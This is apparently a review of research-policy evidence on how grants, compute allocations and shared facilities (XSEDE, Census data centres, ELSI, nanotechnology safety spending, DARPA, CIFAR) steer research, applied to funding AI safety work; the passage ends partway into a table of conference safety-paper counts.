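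The number of authors also rose faster in calculation-heavy subfields, so universities with computers may have attracted people who would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. In that case, part of the gain was a transfer between campuses. By 1969 every university in the study had a computer, which left none for comparison, so the ten-year estimate depends on universities that got one before about 1959, and these early adopters may have had the most to gain.

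### More time on a supercomputer

Most scientists who apply for public compute today already have some, so the campus study, which compared having a computer with having none, doesn't quite make the comparison a funder needs. In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) studied what happens when researchers get more or less of the computing time they need. Their data came from XSEDE, a network of US academic supercomputers. The NSF spent $257 million on XSEDE between 2009 and 2022, when ACCESS replaced it.

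Researchers applied each quarter with a detailed plan, including test runs to show how much computing their project required. A committee of about 60 scientists then recommended an allocation based on what the project needed. Its members made their individual reviews without knowing how much time was available or how much everyone else had requested. Recommendations usually added up to more than the machines could supply, so staff cut them with a formula:

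award = [(1 − G) × Rn + (1 − G) × F × Ro] × size factor

Rn is the part of the recommendation that NSF grants supported, and Ro is the rest. F is a number below 1 that gives NSF-funded work priority. The size factor cuts large awards more than small ones. Staff set G, the general cut, each quarter so that the awards fitted the supply.

Suppose the committee recommends 10 million hours for a project with half its funding from the NSF, and F is 0.75. Ignoring the size factor, the project gets 7 million hours in a busy quarter with G at 0.2 and 8.3 million in a quiet quarter with G at 0.05. This difference is unrelated to the project's quality, so it works like an experiment. Boudou and McKeon compared projects in the same field that started in the same year, adjusting for the committee's recommendation and the NSF's share of the funding. They found no detectable relation between a project's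 cut and the lead researcher's seniority, university or publication record.

The sample contained 711 projects, which received on average about 90 per cent of their recommended computing time. The draft's headline result is that a 10 per cent larger allocation led to 15 per cent more papers, which would mean that each extra hour of compute produces more than the one before. But the draft's tables imply a smaller effect. In the main regression, the share of recommended time allocated has a coefficient of 0.902 on the logarithm of papers, so going from none of the recommended time to all of it would increase papers by about 146 per cent. The 15 per cent figure seems to be a tenth of that. However, logarithmic effects compound, so a rise of ten percentage points increases papers by only about 9 per cent.

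Ten percentage points of the recommendation is also not the same as 10 per cent more compute. An appendix table uses the amount of compute directly and gives a coefficient of 0.611, which means that 10 per cent more compute yields about 6 per cent more papers. The margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 10 per cent, so returns to compute probably diminish. The draft dates from October 2024, and journal referees often catch slips like confusing percentage points with per cent.

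Even 6 per cent may be too high, because Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. A team whose allocation was too small might have run some of its simulations on a university cluster and published the results without mentioning XSEDE. A larger allocation would then raise the count without adding any science. Boudou and McKeon argue that few teams had this option, and researchers they interviewed described university clusters as too small for their work. That is plausible for the largest simulations but less so for routine ones. The sample also leaves out projects with no matching papers, so the estimate can't be used to judge whether more compute would make a failing project succeed.

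Boudou and McKeon measured topics with software that tags each paper's abstract with concepts, then counted how often other XSEDE researchers used the same concepts. Researchers with larger allocations worked on less popular topics. In the draft's estimates, researchers who received ten percentage points more of the recommended time used concepts that others used about 6.5 per cent less. Their papers also became broader, with about 4 per cent more concepts each.

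The evidence that extra compute led to newer topics is much weaker. On average, the concepts in a project's papers were no newer. Only the most up-to-date paper in each project had newer concepts, and that result was barely significant. The paper's text describes the change as four years for every ten percentage points of the recommended compute, but its table gives about four years for going from none of the recommended compute to all of it, which would make the change about five months for every ten points.

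Results about the most extreme paper in a project have another problem. Projects with more compute produced more papers, so their most novel paper would tend to be more novel even if compute had no effect on topics. The larger number of papers could also explain why the least-cited paper in these projects received fewer citations. Average citations and journal standing showed no clear change. The finding on less popular topics is better supported because it also appears in the averages.

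The more important limit for steering is that all these comparisons are within a field. Extra hours might lead a materials scientist to simulate a less common material, but the study does not test whether they lead anyone to leave materials science. The average share of concepts that were new to the lead researcher did not change detectably. More compute seems to have let people explore more topics close to their existing work, which is a modest kind of steering.

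### Effects on people who never use the facility

Counting a facility's users can miss much of its influence. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on individual firms and workers, and for many years it let outside economists analyse them only in secure rooms with a Census employee on site. At first, economists had to travel to its headquarters near Washington. Between 1994 and 2019, 31 data centres with such rooms opened around the country, many at universities and with help from the NSF. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compares economists whose university gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere, using a sample of 10,060 who did mainly empirical work.

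Universities had to apply for a centre, so the hosts were not chosen at random. But the NSF wanted to spread access across the country, which kept some strong departments waiting. Stanford didn't get a centre until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign that economists at the host universities were becoming more productive before the centres opened.

After a centre opened, local economists published about 18 per cent more papers in leading journals. They also roughly doubled their use of the confidential data, but from a very low level, and fewer than 4 in 100 economists in the sample ever published with it. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the data, the gains were only 21 to 25 per cent smaller, so most of the benefit went to people who had never used it.

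Economists at host universities also became 9.3 per cent more likely to work on subjects that the data suited, such as labour, trade and the productivity of firms. Other subjects showed no significant increase. The 9.3 per cent increase may include some direct users, but there were probably too few of them to explain all of it. Exposed economists also cited more papers based on the data and used similar research methods more often.

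Nagaraj and Tranchero think that non-users learned from colleagues what the records could show, then pursued related questions with data that was easier to get. As evidence, they found no gain for economists in departments where few colleagues used the data, and gains only among economists who cited research based on it. The second finding is less convincing, because an economist who moved into the subject for some other reason would cite those papers anyway.

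The Census Bureau wanted research that would improve its own data programmes, and research grew on the topics its records happened to cover. Government reports and other policy documents cited the exposed economists more often. Nagaraj and Tranchero attribute the extra citations to better research on the same kinds of question, not to a move toward policy topics.

The centres were also cheap to run, at a cost of at most about $185,000 a year each. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that this money produced 1.7 to 6.5 times as many leading papers as the same sum in research grants to economists. However, an economist 50 miles from a centre was less than half as likely to use the data. Distance most affected economists without outside funding, because they could not pay an assistant to work on site. An online service removes the journey, but researchers without assistants may still struggle to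 learn a complicated system.

### A games accessory in the laboratory

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) is the study closest to AI in subject. It uses the arrival of the Microsoft Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for the Xbox games console, to study computer scientists and electrical engineers. Microsoft released the Kinect in November 2010. Hackers soon wrote software that connected it to ordinary computers, against Microsoft's initial wishes, and engineers found that they could use it for research. Nobody had designed the Kinect for science, so the timing of its release is unlikely to reflect where the research was heading.

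Before the Kinect, researchers needed expensive equipment and their own algorithms to track movement in three dimensions. An earlier draft of the study, *The Cost of Research Tools and the Direction of Innovation*, reports that the cost of equipment fell from several thousand dollars to about $150. The Kinect also did much of the technical work automatically. It therefore reduced the cost of entering the field, whereas a grant only compensates researchers for that cost.

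Both established motion-sensing researchers and newcomers published more afterwards and covered a wider range of topics. In the draft, the range grew by 47 to 49 per cent among newcomers and 6 to 7 per cent among established researchers. One newcomer who had worked on sound waves began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

The figure for newcomers needs some caution, because in the draft Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers as researchers who entered motion-sensing after the Kinect appeared. People who take up one new subject may have been about to take up several anyway. When Furman and Teodoridis removed newcomers' motion-sensing papers from the count, the range of their remaining work still grew almost as much. This makes it less likely that the result comes simply from counting the new subject, but the researchers who entered may still have been unusually likely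 to branch out.

### Supercomputers and computer science

*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) examines which university departments benefit from having a powerful computer on campus. It divides 212 institutions into those with and without a machine on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and compares how efficiently their departments turned resources into research. According to HPCwire, the resources were the number of academics and the entrance-test scores of graduate students, and the output was publications and doctorates.

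Chemistry departments with a supercomputer on campus were about twice as efficient as those without one, and civil engineering departments were about 35 per cent more efficient. Physics also benefited, but computer science, economics and English did not.

The study predates the period when many computer scientists trained very large neural networks, which may help explain its result for computer science. A department that proves theorems or designs software has little use for a supercomputer, and one that needs many processors may have its own. A faster university supercomputer would not have helped computer scientists if the existing one was not limiting their work.

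However, Apon and colleagues also found a benefit for history departments. Few historians use supercomputers, so a more likely explanation is that universities with supercomputers have other advantages that help some departments, such as more money. Wealth could also explain part of the gain in chemistry. The study has nothing like the staggered installations of the 1950s or the XSEDE formula to separate the effect of supercomputers from that of wealth.

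The TOP500 list is also a crude measure of the computing available to researchers. A university could have no machine on the list and still give its staff plenty of time on a national network like XSEDE. *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (2025) describes later work that tried to address the list's decreasing usefulness as a proxy for a university's computing capacity.

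Apon's earlier study from the University of Arkansas, *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*, reports that universities with listed machines won more NSF funding and published more than their own historical averages, but that the value of a one-off investment declined rapidly, with effects visible within two years. A programme that buys a cluster and does not replace it may therefore affect research only briefly, whatever the topic.

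### Which questions a facility favours

Together, these studies suggest that compute shifts research toward topics that a lack of compute was holding back. The argument is that researchers have many questions they would like to answer, each needing a different combination of ideas, skill, data and machinery. A new facility makes one of those inputs easier to get, so work grows fastest on questions where that input was the main thing missing. The funder's preferences affect the result only through its choice of facility and its rules for access.

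General computing time could therefore increase the amount of AI safety research while reducing its share of all AI research. Suppose safety papers make up 5 per cent of AI papers. If computing time increased safety research by 31 per cent, as it did for the most calculation-heavy subfields in the campus study, and all other AI research by 17 per cent, as it did for the least calculation-heavy, the safety share would rise to about 5.6 per cent. If the two rates were swapped, safety research would still grow by 17 per cent, but its share would fall to about 4.5 per cent. These rates come from the arrival of the first computers, so a modern programme would probably change the share by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

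Whether free GPU time would favour safety or capabilities research depends on whether safety researchers are shorter of compute than other AI researchers. Surveys are a better way to find this out, but the campus study suggests another. Aldighieri and Malpassi predicted who would benefit from computers by looking for people who were already struggling without them. An AI funder could look for papers whose authors tested an idea on a small model and said they could not afford a large one, or studied only a model's outputs because they had no access to its internals. If most of these papers are about improving performance, free GPU time is likely to favour capabilities research.

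A funder has more control over the direction of research if it builds a narrower tool. The Census data centres offered one kind of record, and research grew on the topics those records suited. A hosted service for inspecting the internals of AI models is similarly narrow and would favour interpretability research. If the Census result applies here too, the service could also influence researchers who never log in, provided that some of their colleagues do. That is a reason to have several users in each department, even if spreading the same number across more departments would look fairer.

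Narrow tools can have broad effects. The Kinect only sensed motion, yet newcomers who adopted it also branched out in work unrelated to motion. Similarly, people who learn to read a model's internals on a public service may use that knowledge to make models more capable.

Some of these shifts may also have happened because scientists choose projects to suit the available equipment. The economist Robert Solow worried that his colleagues would turn to marginal questions because they had a lot of data. The evidence here is mostly against that worry. Citations per paper rose after the first computers arrived. After the Census centres opened, local economists' citation-weighted output rose by 25 to 35 per cent, a larger increase than in their number of papers in leading journals. Average citations per XSEDE paper did not clearly fall as allocations grew. However, citations reflect what other researchers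 value, and those researchers may have been drawn to the same equipment.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The first campus computers replaced pencils and mechanical calculators, and almost at once made calculation about a thousand times faster. A modern allocation usually gives researchers more of something they already have, so the XSEDE study is the better guide to its effects. That study found a shift toward less popular topics but did not test whether anyone changed field. A hosted service that lets researchers do something they could not do at all before is more like the first campus computers.

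AI researchers also have more alternatives. An academic in 1955 whose university had no computer could hardly get time on one, which is why the triple-difference design works. A machine-learning researcher who fails to get public compute can rent GPUs, use a smaller model or find a collaborator at a company. These alternatives cost money or limit the researcher's freedom, but they reduce the difference that a public allocation makes. The effect should therefore be largest for experiments that need more GPUs than a grant can cover.

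Public supercomputers have so far played a small part in AI research. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science*, searched the acknowledgements of more than five million AI papers for terms such as "supercomputer" and found them in only about 1 per cent of AI papers from 2024. In checks at two universities, the search caught between 62 and 70 per cent of the papers that used such machines, and it would also miss many people who rented GPUs from a cloud company. Even allowing for these gaps, most AI research evidently does not use supercomputers.

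Supercomputing papers that involve AI usually apply it to another field. Almost 15 per cent of supercomputing papers from 2024 did this, while about 4 per cent tried to advance AI itself. Aldighieri and Malpassi used language models to classify thousands of old papers for their own study, and they thank the NAIRR Pilot for computing resources. An open programme of AI compute will attract many good projects like this one that are neither safety nor capabilities research.

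Bianchini and colleagues also report that papers combining AI with supercomputing are up to five times as likely to be among the most cited. This is a correlation, and strong research groups are both better at winning machine time and more likely to write papers that others cite. In the campus study, academics who took up computers had 4.3 times as many citations over their careers as comparable colleagues who did not, but part of that advantage existed before they had access. Bianchini and colleagues adjusted some of their estimates for researchers' earlier citations and affiliations, but these don't measure everything that makes a group successful.

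Another difference is that companies now own most of the best equipment. An AI company may have already solved internally a problem that no university has the compute to study. Public compute would then produce a paper that is new to the scientific literature but adds little to what the leading developers know. This is less of a concern for research that companies have reasons to avoid or keep private, such as independent tests of their models. Such work can be worth funding even when a company has already done it, because outsiders have no other way to check the result.

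## Histories of earlier attempts to steer a technology

The natural experiments on grants and shared machines follow scientists for about ten years, and none tested the effect of reserving money for research on a technology's harms. Histories of earlier programmes cover longer periods and include closer precedents, but they lack a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of cause. The Human Genome Project and the US nanotechnology programme both paid for research on the dangers of the technology they were promoting. The US military's Strategic Computing programme and a small Canadian programme on neural networks tried to advance AI.

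### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its US planners expected it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. In October 1988 James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, became the project's first director at the NIH. He announced at a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. Many people feared that employers and insurers would use genetic information against them, and some remembered the forced sterilisations of the eugenics movement.

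The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) gave grants to lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and clinicians. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how its share of the budget was set. The NIH's genome centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), began with 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other US sponsor, reserved 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing for having no plan to do so. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum for the NIH centre.

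ELSI resembles AI policy research more than alignment research, since most of its grantees studied how people would use genetic information. But few countries have reserved a share of a technology's research budget for so long, so ELSI is the best available test of that approach.

The money created a field of research. Annual NIH spending rose from $1.5 million in 1990 to $10.6 million in 1999, according to the official review, *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications* (ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, 2000). By then the two agencies had spent more than $76 million on over 285 projects. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij note in *Adapt or perish* (2014) that the NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics. According to Dolan and colleagues, there was almost no literature before the programme on how to think about the social effects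 of a new technology. Scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books.

However, Hanna (1995) reports in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* that the first grantees were all specialists in genetics and ethics who had already published widely on their proposed topics. Myers's work on NIH grants would predict this, because the researchers closest to a call are the cheapest to recruit. New people came later, partly through training. In 2020 NHGRI spent 18 per cent of its ELSI budget, about $4 million, on training programmes.

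According to the official review, ELSI applications also consistently received lower scores than other NIH applications, so without the set-aside many would probably have lost to laboratory science in an open competition for NIH money. The low-scoring proposals weren't necessarily poor. One proposal might combine genetics, law and anthropology, and the NIH assembled a new panel for each round, so reviewers had little chance to agree on what good work in such a mixture looked like.

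Some of the growth might have happened anyway. *Mapping ethical, legal, & social implications (ELSI) of assisted reproductive technologies* counted papers on the ethics of fertility treatment, a field with no equivalent of the Human Genome Project to pay for them. The number of these papers grew by about 12 per cent a year between 1999 and 2019, while the whole literature on fertility treatment grew by only 1.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015. Ethicists evidently study new medical technologies even without a reserved share of a large budget, although a literature that starts small can grow quickly in percentage terms.

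### Its hold on genome science

ELSI had much less influence on genome science than on bioethics. Hanna, a policy consultant, thought it supported academic research well but had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. Its researchers also concentrated on what would happen once genetic tests reached clinics, insurers and employers. Hanna found only one grant directly about the project's effect on science, a $100,000 study of ties between universities and industry. Yet Watson soon clashed with the head of the NIH over patents and conflicts of interest within the project, and the dispute contributed to Watson's resignation.

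For a few years, the programme's advisers had more influence than its grantees. A joint working group set up task forces on insurance and privacy, and its proposals went to the White House team drafting health care reform. In February 1996 its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned after Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews accused Collins's centre of interfering with the group's budget and statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy was limited because it wasn't a free-standing commission. The remaining members resigned after an outside review, and by 1997 the group had stopped advising the two agencies.

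Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to end a group whose agenda did not match the NIH's, or that the review may simply have moved the group's policy work to other committees, few of which were truly independent of the NIH. In either case, the scientists who ran the project controlled the budget of the people examining it.

Watson may never have wanted the programme to have much power. Andrews later reported him saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", though she had fallen out with the programme by the time she published the remark. Some observers called the ELSI money a political tax he paid to protect the science, but people who worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely believed the programme was needed.

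ELSI did change how geneticists treat the people they study. In 1994 the programme supported a meeting on research that uses stored tissue samples, and its recommendations on consent appeared in a leading medical journal. Many geneticists thought them too restrictive, but five years later the official review found that many of the recommendations were becoming standard. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI work with influencing the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination and the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. Other groups campaigned for both outcomes, so historians can't isolate ELSI's contribution.

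None of these changes affected how fast laboratories sequenced DNA or which technologies they developed, so ELSI offers little support for the idea that a reserved share slows a technology or redirects its developers. AI safety research may influence developers more directly, because engineers can use an alignment method or a test for dangerous abilities when building a model, whereas the engineers of sequencing machines had no comparable use for a paper on insurance discrimination.

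The NIH's application form also shaped the field. It was the agency's standard form for large laboratory studies and required detailed plans and budgets. According to the official review, this probably discouraged philosophers and lawyers, whose projects might need only one person and a little money, and encouraged some applicants to pad their proposals. The portfolio filled with surveys and clinical studies. A public computing programme could distort research in a similar way if its forms suited large training runs better than small experiments on existing models.

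### Safety research in the nanotechnology programme

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Some materials become stronger or more chemically reactive at this scale, so a substance that is safe in bulk may not be safe as tiny particles. The US government has coordinated its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001.

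Safety research had commercial value in nanotechnology. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) lists environmental, health and safety concerns among the possible barriers to getting products to market. Companies that wanted to sell nanomaterials therefore had some reason to want government research on the risks, whereas genome scientists had little to gain from ELSI beyond avoiding political conflict.

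Each agency in the initiative chose how much to spend on safety research, and officials added up the results. Congress had not set a fixed share, as it had for ELSI. In 2006 the agencies spent $37.7 million on research mainly about environmental, health and safety risks, or 3 per cent of the initiative's $1.3 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2012 that this spending had reached about $90 million by 2010, or about 5 per cent of the total. Safety spending had risen to about 2.4 times its 2006 level in four years, while the initiative's total spending had grown by about 40 per cent.

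The government could say how much it was spending on safety, but nobody established whether 5 per cent was enough. GAO asked the White House science office to coordinate estimates of what the necessary safety research would cost. GAO recorded the recommendation as closed without action after a nanotechnology official confirmed in June 2016 that no such estimates existed.

The share has since fallen. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts spending on "responsible development" at $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4 per cent of the total. This category may not match GAO's, so the size of the fall since 2010 is uncertain. The president's request for 2026 would lower the share much further, cutting the whole initiative by about a third from 2025 but responsible development by about two-thirds, to $15.5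 million.

The NIH would have the largest single loss within that category, with funding falling from $19.1 million to $8.2 million. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies hazards to workers, had $8 million for nanotechnology in 2025, all of it for responsible development, and would receive nothing under the request. Specialised safety agencies are easy to cut when budgets shrink, because a government can close their programmes without affecting the research that leads to products.

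### Relabelled research

The nanotechnology figures also offer the best historical evidence on relabelling, although most of it concerns agencies rather than scientists. GAO checked the projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2006. According to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, 22 of the 119 projects, accounting for about a fifth of the reported money, were not really about the risks of nanotechnology. GAO repeated the exercise for 2010, and for 18 per cent of the projects it reviewed, it was unclear whether they were mainly about risk.

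Mislabelling on this scale greatly affects the level of spending but not its growth. Removing a fifth of the 2006 figure leaves about $30 million, or 2.3 per cent of the total. Removing 18 per cent of the 2010 figure leaves about $74 million, or 4.1 per cent, if the doubtful projects were of average size. Safety spending would still have more than doubled. Mislabelling could explain the increase only if it had become much more common, but GAO found it about equally common in both of its checks. GAO also warned that agencies did not always report comparable data, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

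The total for nanotechnology itself also depends on what each agency chooses to count as nanotechnology, so an agency can raise it without funding anything new. NASA's recent figures, for example, include work in its science division that it had not reported before. The government also counts awards to small companies as nanotechnology, even though some of the agencies' calls for proposals never mention the word. Computer chips have had nanoscale parts for many years, so much ordinary electronics research could qualify.

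In these cases, officials relabelled research after funding it, without any action by the researchers. Checking proposals more strictly, the remedy for applicants who rename their projects, would not help if an agency later counts unrelated work as safety research to satisfy a legislature. An outside auditor can catch this relabelling cheaply by reading a sample of projects, as GAO did.

The audits do not establish how many scientists reworded their own proposals to attract nanotechnology money. Some could have done so honestly. For example, a toxicologist who had spent years studying how fine soot damages the lungs could apply the same methods to manufactured nanoparticles and call the work nanotoxicology. The study and the material would be new, but the toxicologist's research would change much less than the label suggests.

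### Whether safety spending kept pace

The two programmes followed different paths once their safety shares had reached about 5 per cent.

| Programme and year | Total budget | Research on harms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHGRI research grants, 2018 | $391 million | $21 million | 5.4% |
| NHGRI research grants, 2021 | $437 million | $23 million | 5.3% |
| Nanotechnology, 2006 | $1,300 million | $38 million | 3% |
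| Nanotechnology, 2010 | about $1,800 million | $90 million | 5% |
| Nanotechnology, 2024 | $2,248 million | $54 million | 2.4% |
| Nanotechnology, 2026 (requested) | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

ELSI's share stayed just above the legal minimum every year from 2018 to 2021, at between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent. An institute free to choose would be unlikely to settle on almost exactly the minimum, which suggests that the rule keeps spending from falling lower but also acts as a maximum in practice. Watson had said that the share might reach 10 per cent by 1996, and Troy Duster, the sociologist who briefly replaced Andrews, asked why it shouldn't be 50, but neither happened.

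The Department of Energy's ELSI programme, part of the same project, offers a rough comparison. It began at about the same time as the NIH programme, but the 1993 law did not cover it. In 2000 a single official was running it alongside other programmes, and the department eventually closed it, while the NIH programme is still running. The law may not be the only reason for the difference, since the department had different priorities and started with a smaller ethics budget, but the contrast fits what happened in nanotechnology.

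Legal protection doesn't remove all uncertainty for researchers. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the set-aside at $23.53 million in 2023, and NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposes to continue the grants with only minor changes. Yet the institute has lost its communications staff and could not update its website. In NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), the institute's advisers urge it to tell researchers that their work is valued and that money is still available. If expectations draw academics to a topic, as Xia's study of industrial plants suggests, doubts about a programme's future could drive them away even if its budget stays the same.

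Other countries have also tried fixed shares. The Dutch government allocated €189 million to genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4 per cent, about €7.6 million, for its social and ethical aspects. A later Dutch programme reserved 5 per cent, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have reserved 2 to 5 per cent. *From reading to writing genomes* describes ELSI as a template for funders in the US and abroad, despite frequent criticism. The figures cluster around 5 per cent, probably because funders copied one another.

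A steady share of one budget is a weak measure of whether research on harms kept pace with the technology. The 5 per cent applies only to NHGRI's budget, while other NIH institutes, hospitals and companies now do a great deal of genomics. The cost of sequencing a human genome also fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later, so each dollar spent on sequencing came to buy at least 100,000 times as much data. Ethics research depends on scholars' time and did not become cheaper in the same way.

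By the most generous measure, ELSI funding kept pace with its parent institute's spending, while nanotechnology safety funding did so for only a few years. These records do not show that either kept pace with the technology by any stronger measure. A fixed safety share in a public AI programme would have the same weakness, because most AI spending is private and a rule about public money would not apply to it.

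### Strategic Computing and shared chip-making

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, used goals and shared facilities to advance AI in the 1980s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that the growth of American AI research depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA. DARPA almost certainly influenced the field as a whole, but it's harder to tell which of its methods worked.

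The Strategic Computing programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, it aimed to advance machine intelligence by coordinating the development of chips, computers and software. Its planners also promised the Army robotic vehicles, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles.

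DARPA's leaders disagreed about whether to name these products in advance. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought technological progress was too uncertain for such promises. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, agreed that it was uncertain but believed DARPA would not get a larger computing budget without making them. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management* credits Cooper's willingness to describe applications with selling the programme in Washington.

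The programme's goals helped to raise money but were less reliable as predictions of what researchers could achieve. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the programme's history in detail, and Gwern's review of the book, *ARPA and SCI*, describes the results as mixed. The review suggests that several goals ran into bottlenecks that no amount of effort could have overcome at the time. Computers of the 1980s were far too slow for the methods that later made machines good at recognising images and speech. The programme did steer researchers toward building a robotic vehicle, but that goal would take decades longer than the plan allowed.

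MOSIS, DARPA's shared chip-making service, did not ask for such a forecast. Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and much of the cost of a small order comes from preparing the production run. MOSIS combined designs from many research groups on the same wafer. For instance, if a run cost $50,000 and carried 25 designs, each group would pay $2,000. The Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA Silicon Broker* emphasises that the service also shortened the wait between designing a chip and testing it, so researchers could learn from their mistakes sooner.

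DARPA used a similar approach for AI researchers, many of whom could not afford the computers they needed. Ronald Ohlander, who managed many of DARPA's AI projects, set up a scheme to acquire machines for these researchers. The Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* explains that they needed the machines to continue their existing research. The scheme therefore removed an obstacle without changing anyone's topic. DARPA had steered the research earlier, when it decided which groups to fund.

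That division of labour could work for a public AI programme too. Funders would choose researchers and problems through grants, and a shared facility would then make the chosen researchers more productive. Giving everyone the same facility would speed up whatever they were already doing. MOSIS did favour one kind of work, because only chip designers had a use for it.

DARPA used facilities and goals on different problems, so its record doesn't show that facilities work better. Chip technology in the early 1980s was still far from its physical limits, so almost anything that let designers test ideas faster was likely to lead to progress. Machine intelligence lacked computing power, data and good methods. A chip-making service could not have produced a competent robotic driver in 1990 either, and a goal such as doubling the speed of a research chip might well have succeeded.

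The two methods also depended on each other politically. Cooper's promises of vehicles and battle software helped secure money for computers that researchers used for their own purposes. A legislature may be more willing to fund AI safety if offered a specific product, such as a reliable test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The shared equipment may then remain useful for much longer than the original goal.

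### Canada's neural-network programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported research on neural networks when most AI researchers thought them unpromising. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal connections, and nearly all of today's leading AI models use them. CIFAR, a charity that receives government money, mainly gives fellowships to researchers who already have university jobs and brings them together, so its methods were much more modest than DARPA's.

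CIFAR became involved long before the field was successful. CIFAR's *40 years* dates its first AI programme to 1983. The neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton told CIFAR in an interview that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR had offered him a fellowship. In 2004, according to CIFAR (2024), Hinton and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Yann LeCun, who was working on similar methods in New York, also joined. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

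*Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) describes advances that came out of the pioneers' work together. Hinton recalls that the fellowship was one reason he moved to Toronto. This is stronger evidence of cause than most histories can offer, because it concerns a specific decision. It explains why an important researcher and his future students were in Toronto, but it doesn't suggest that he would otherwise have given up neural networks, which he already studied before the move.

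The 2004 programme was similar. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had university posts and had worked on neural networks for years, so the programme did not have to persuade them to change topic. It probably helped them exchange ideas, and it showed students that a respected institution took the subject seriously. Such support can matter because, as in Acemoglu's model, people who stay keep an unfashionable field alive, but these three might have stayed without it.

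The field's success also depended on hardware and data that CIFAR did not provide. Neural networks overtook rival methods around 2012, when researchers could use GPUs to train them on millions of labelled images. Without that hardware, the programme's members might now be seen as talented researchers who backed the wrong idea. Strategic Computing spent far more money but began two decades before CIFAR's programme, when computers were much slower. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence on whether small, patient programmes work better than large ones with deadlines.

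Most accounts of CIFAR's role come from CIFAR itself, and people retell the story because the field it funded later succeeded. A fair test would include every unfashionable field that a funder supported, most of which probably stayed unfashionable. For example, CIFAR credits its 1983 programme with significant contributions to computer vision and knowledge representation, but the programme's best-known link to modern AI is that Hinton was an early member.

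CIFAR probably deserves credit for bringing Hinton to Canada and for helping a scattered group work together sooner than it otherwise would have. The evidence doesn't support the larger claim that it rescued neural network research. Even the smaller achievement would have been a bargain, given what such programmes cost. To repeat it, a funder would have to find capable people already committed to a neglected subject.

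A government would also have to wait for results. Anyone evaluating the neural-network programme in 2009, five years after it began, would have found a small group whose methods most AI researchers still ignored. The apparent lack of publications from early grants was likewise a major concern for ELSI's managers, but later projects did much better. A government that judged a new safety programme by its first few years of papers could easily close one that was about to succeed, although a programme that was going to fail would look much the same at that stage.

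## Counts of AI safety papers and of who paid for them

AI safety research grew quickly while governments were only beginning to offer AI researchers free computing time. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the growth is fairly easy to measure. In 2019, 0.3 per cent of the papers at three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) were about AI safety. By 2026 the share was 8.3 per cent at ICML and ICLR, the only two counted that year. Anyone who credits a public programme with steering researchers toward safety has to show that it added to a rise already under way.

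### How language models counted the papers

These figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

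| Year | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety as a share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
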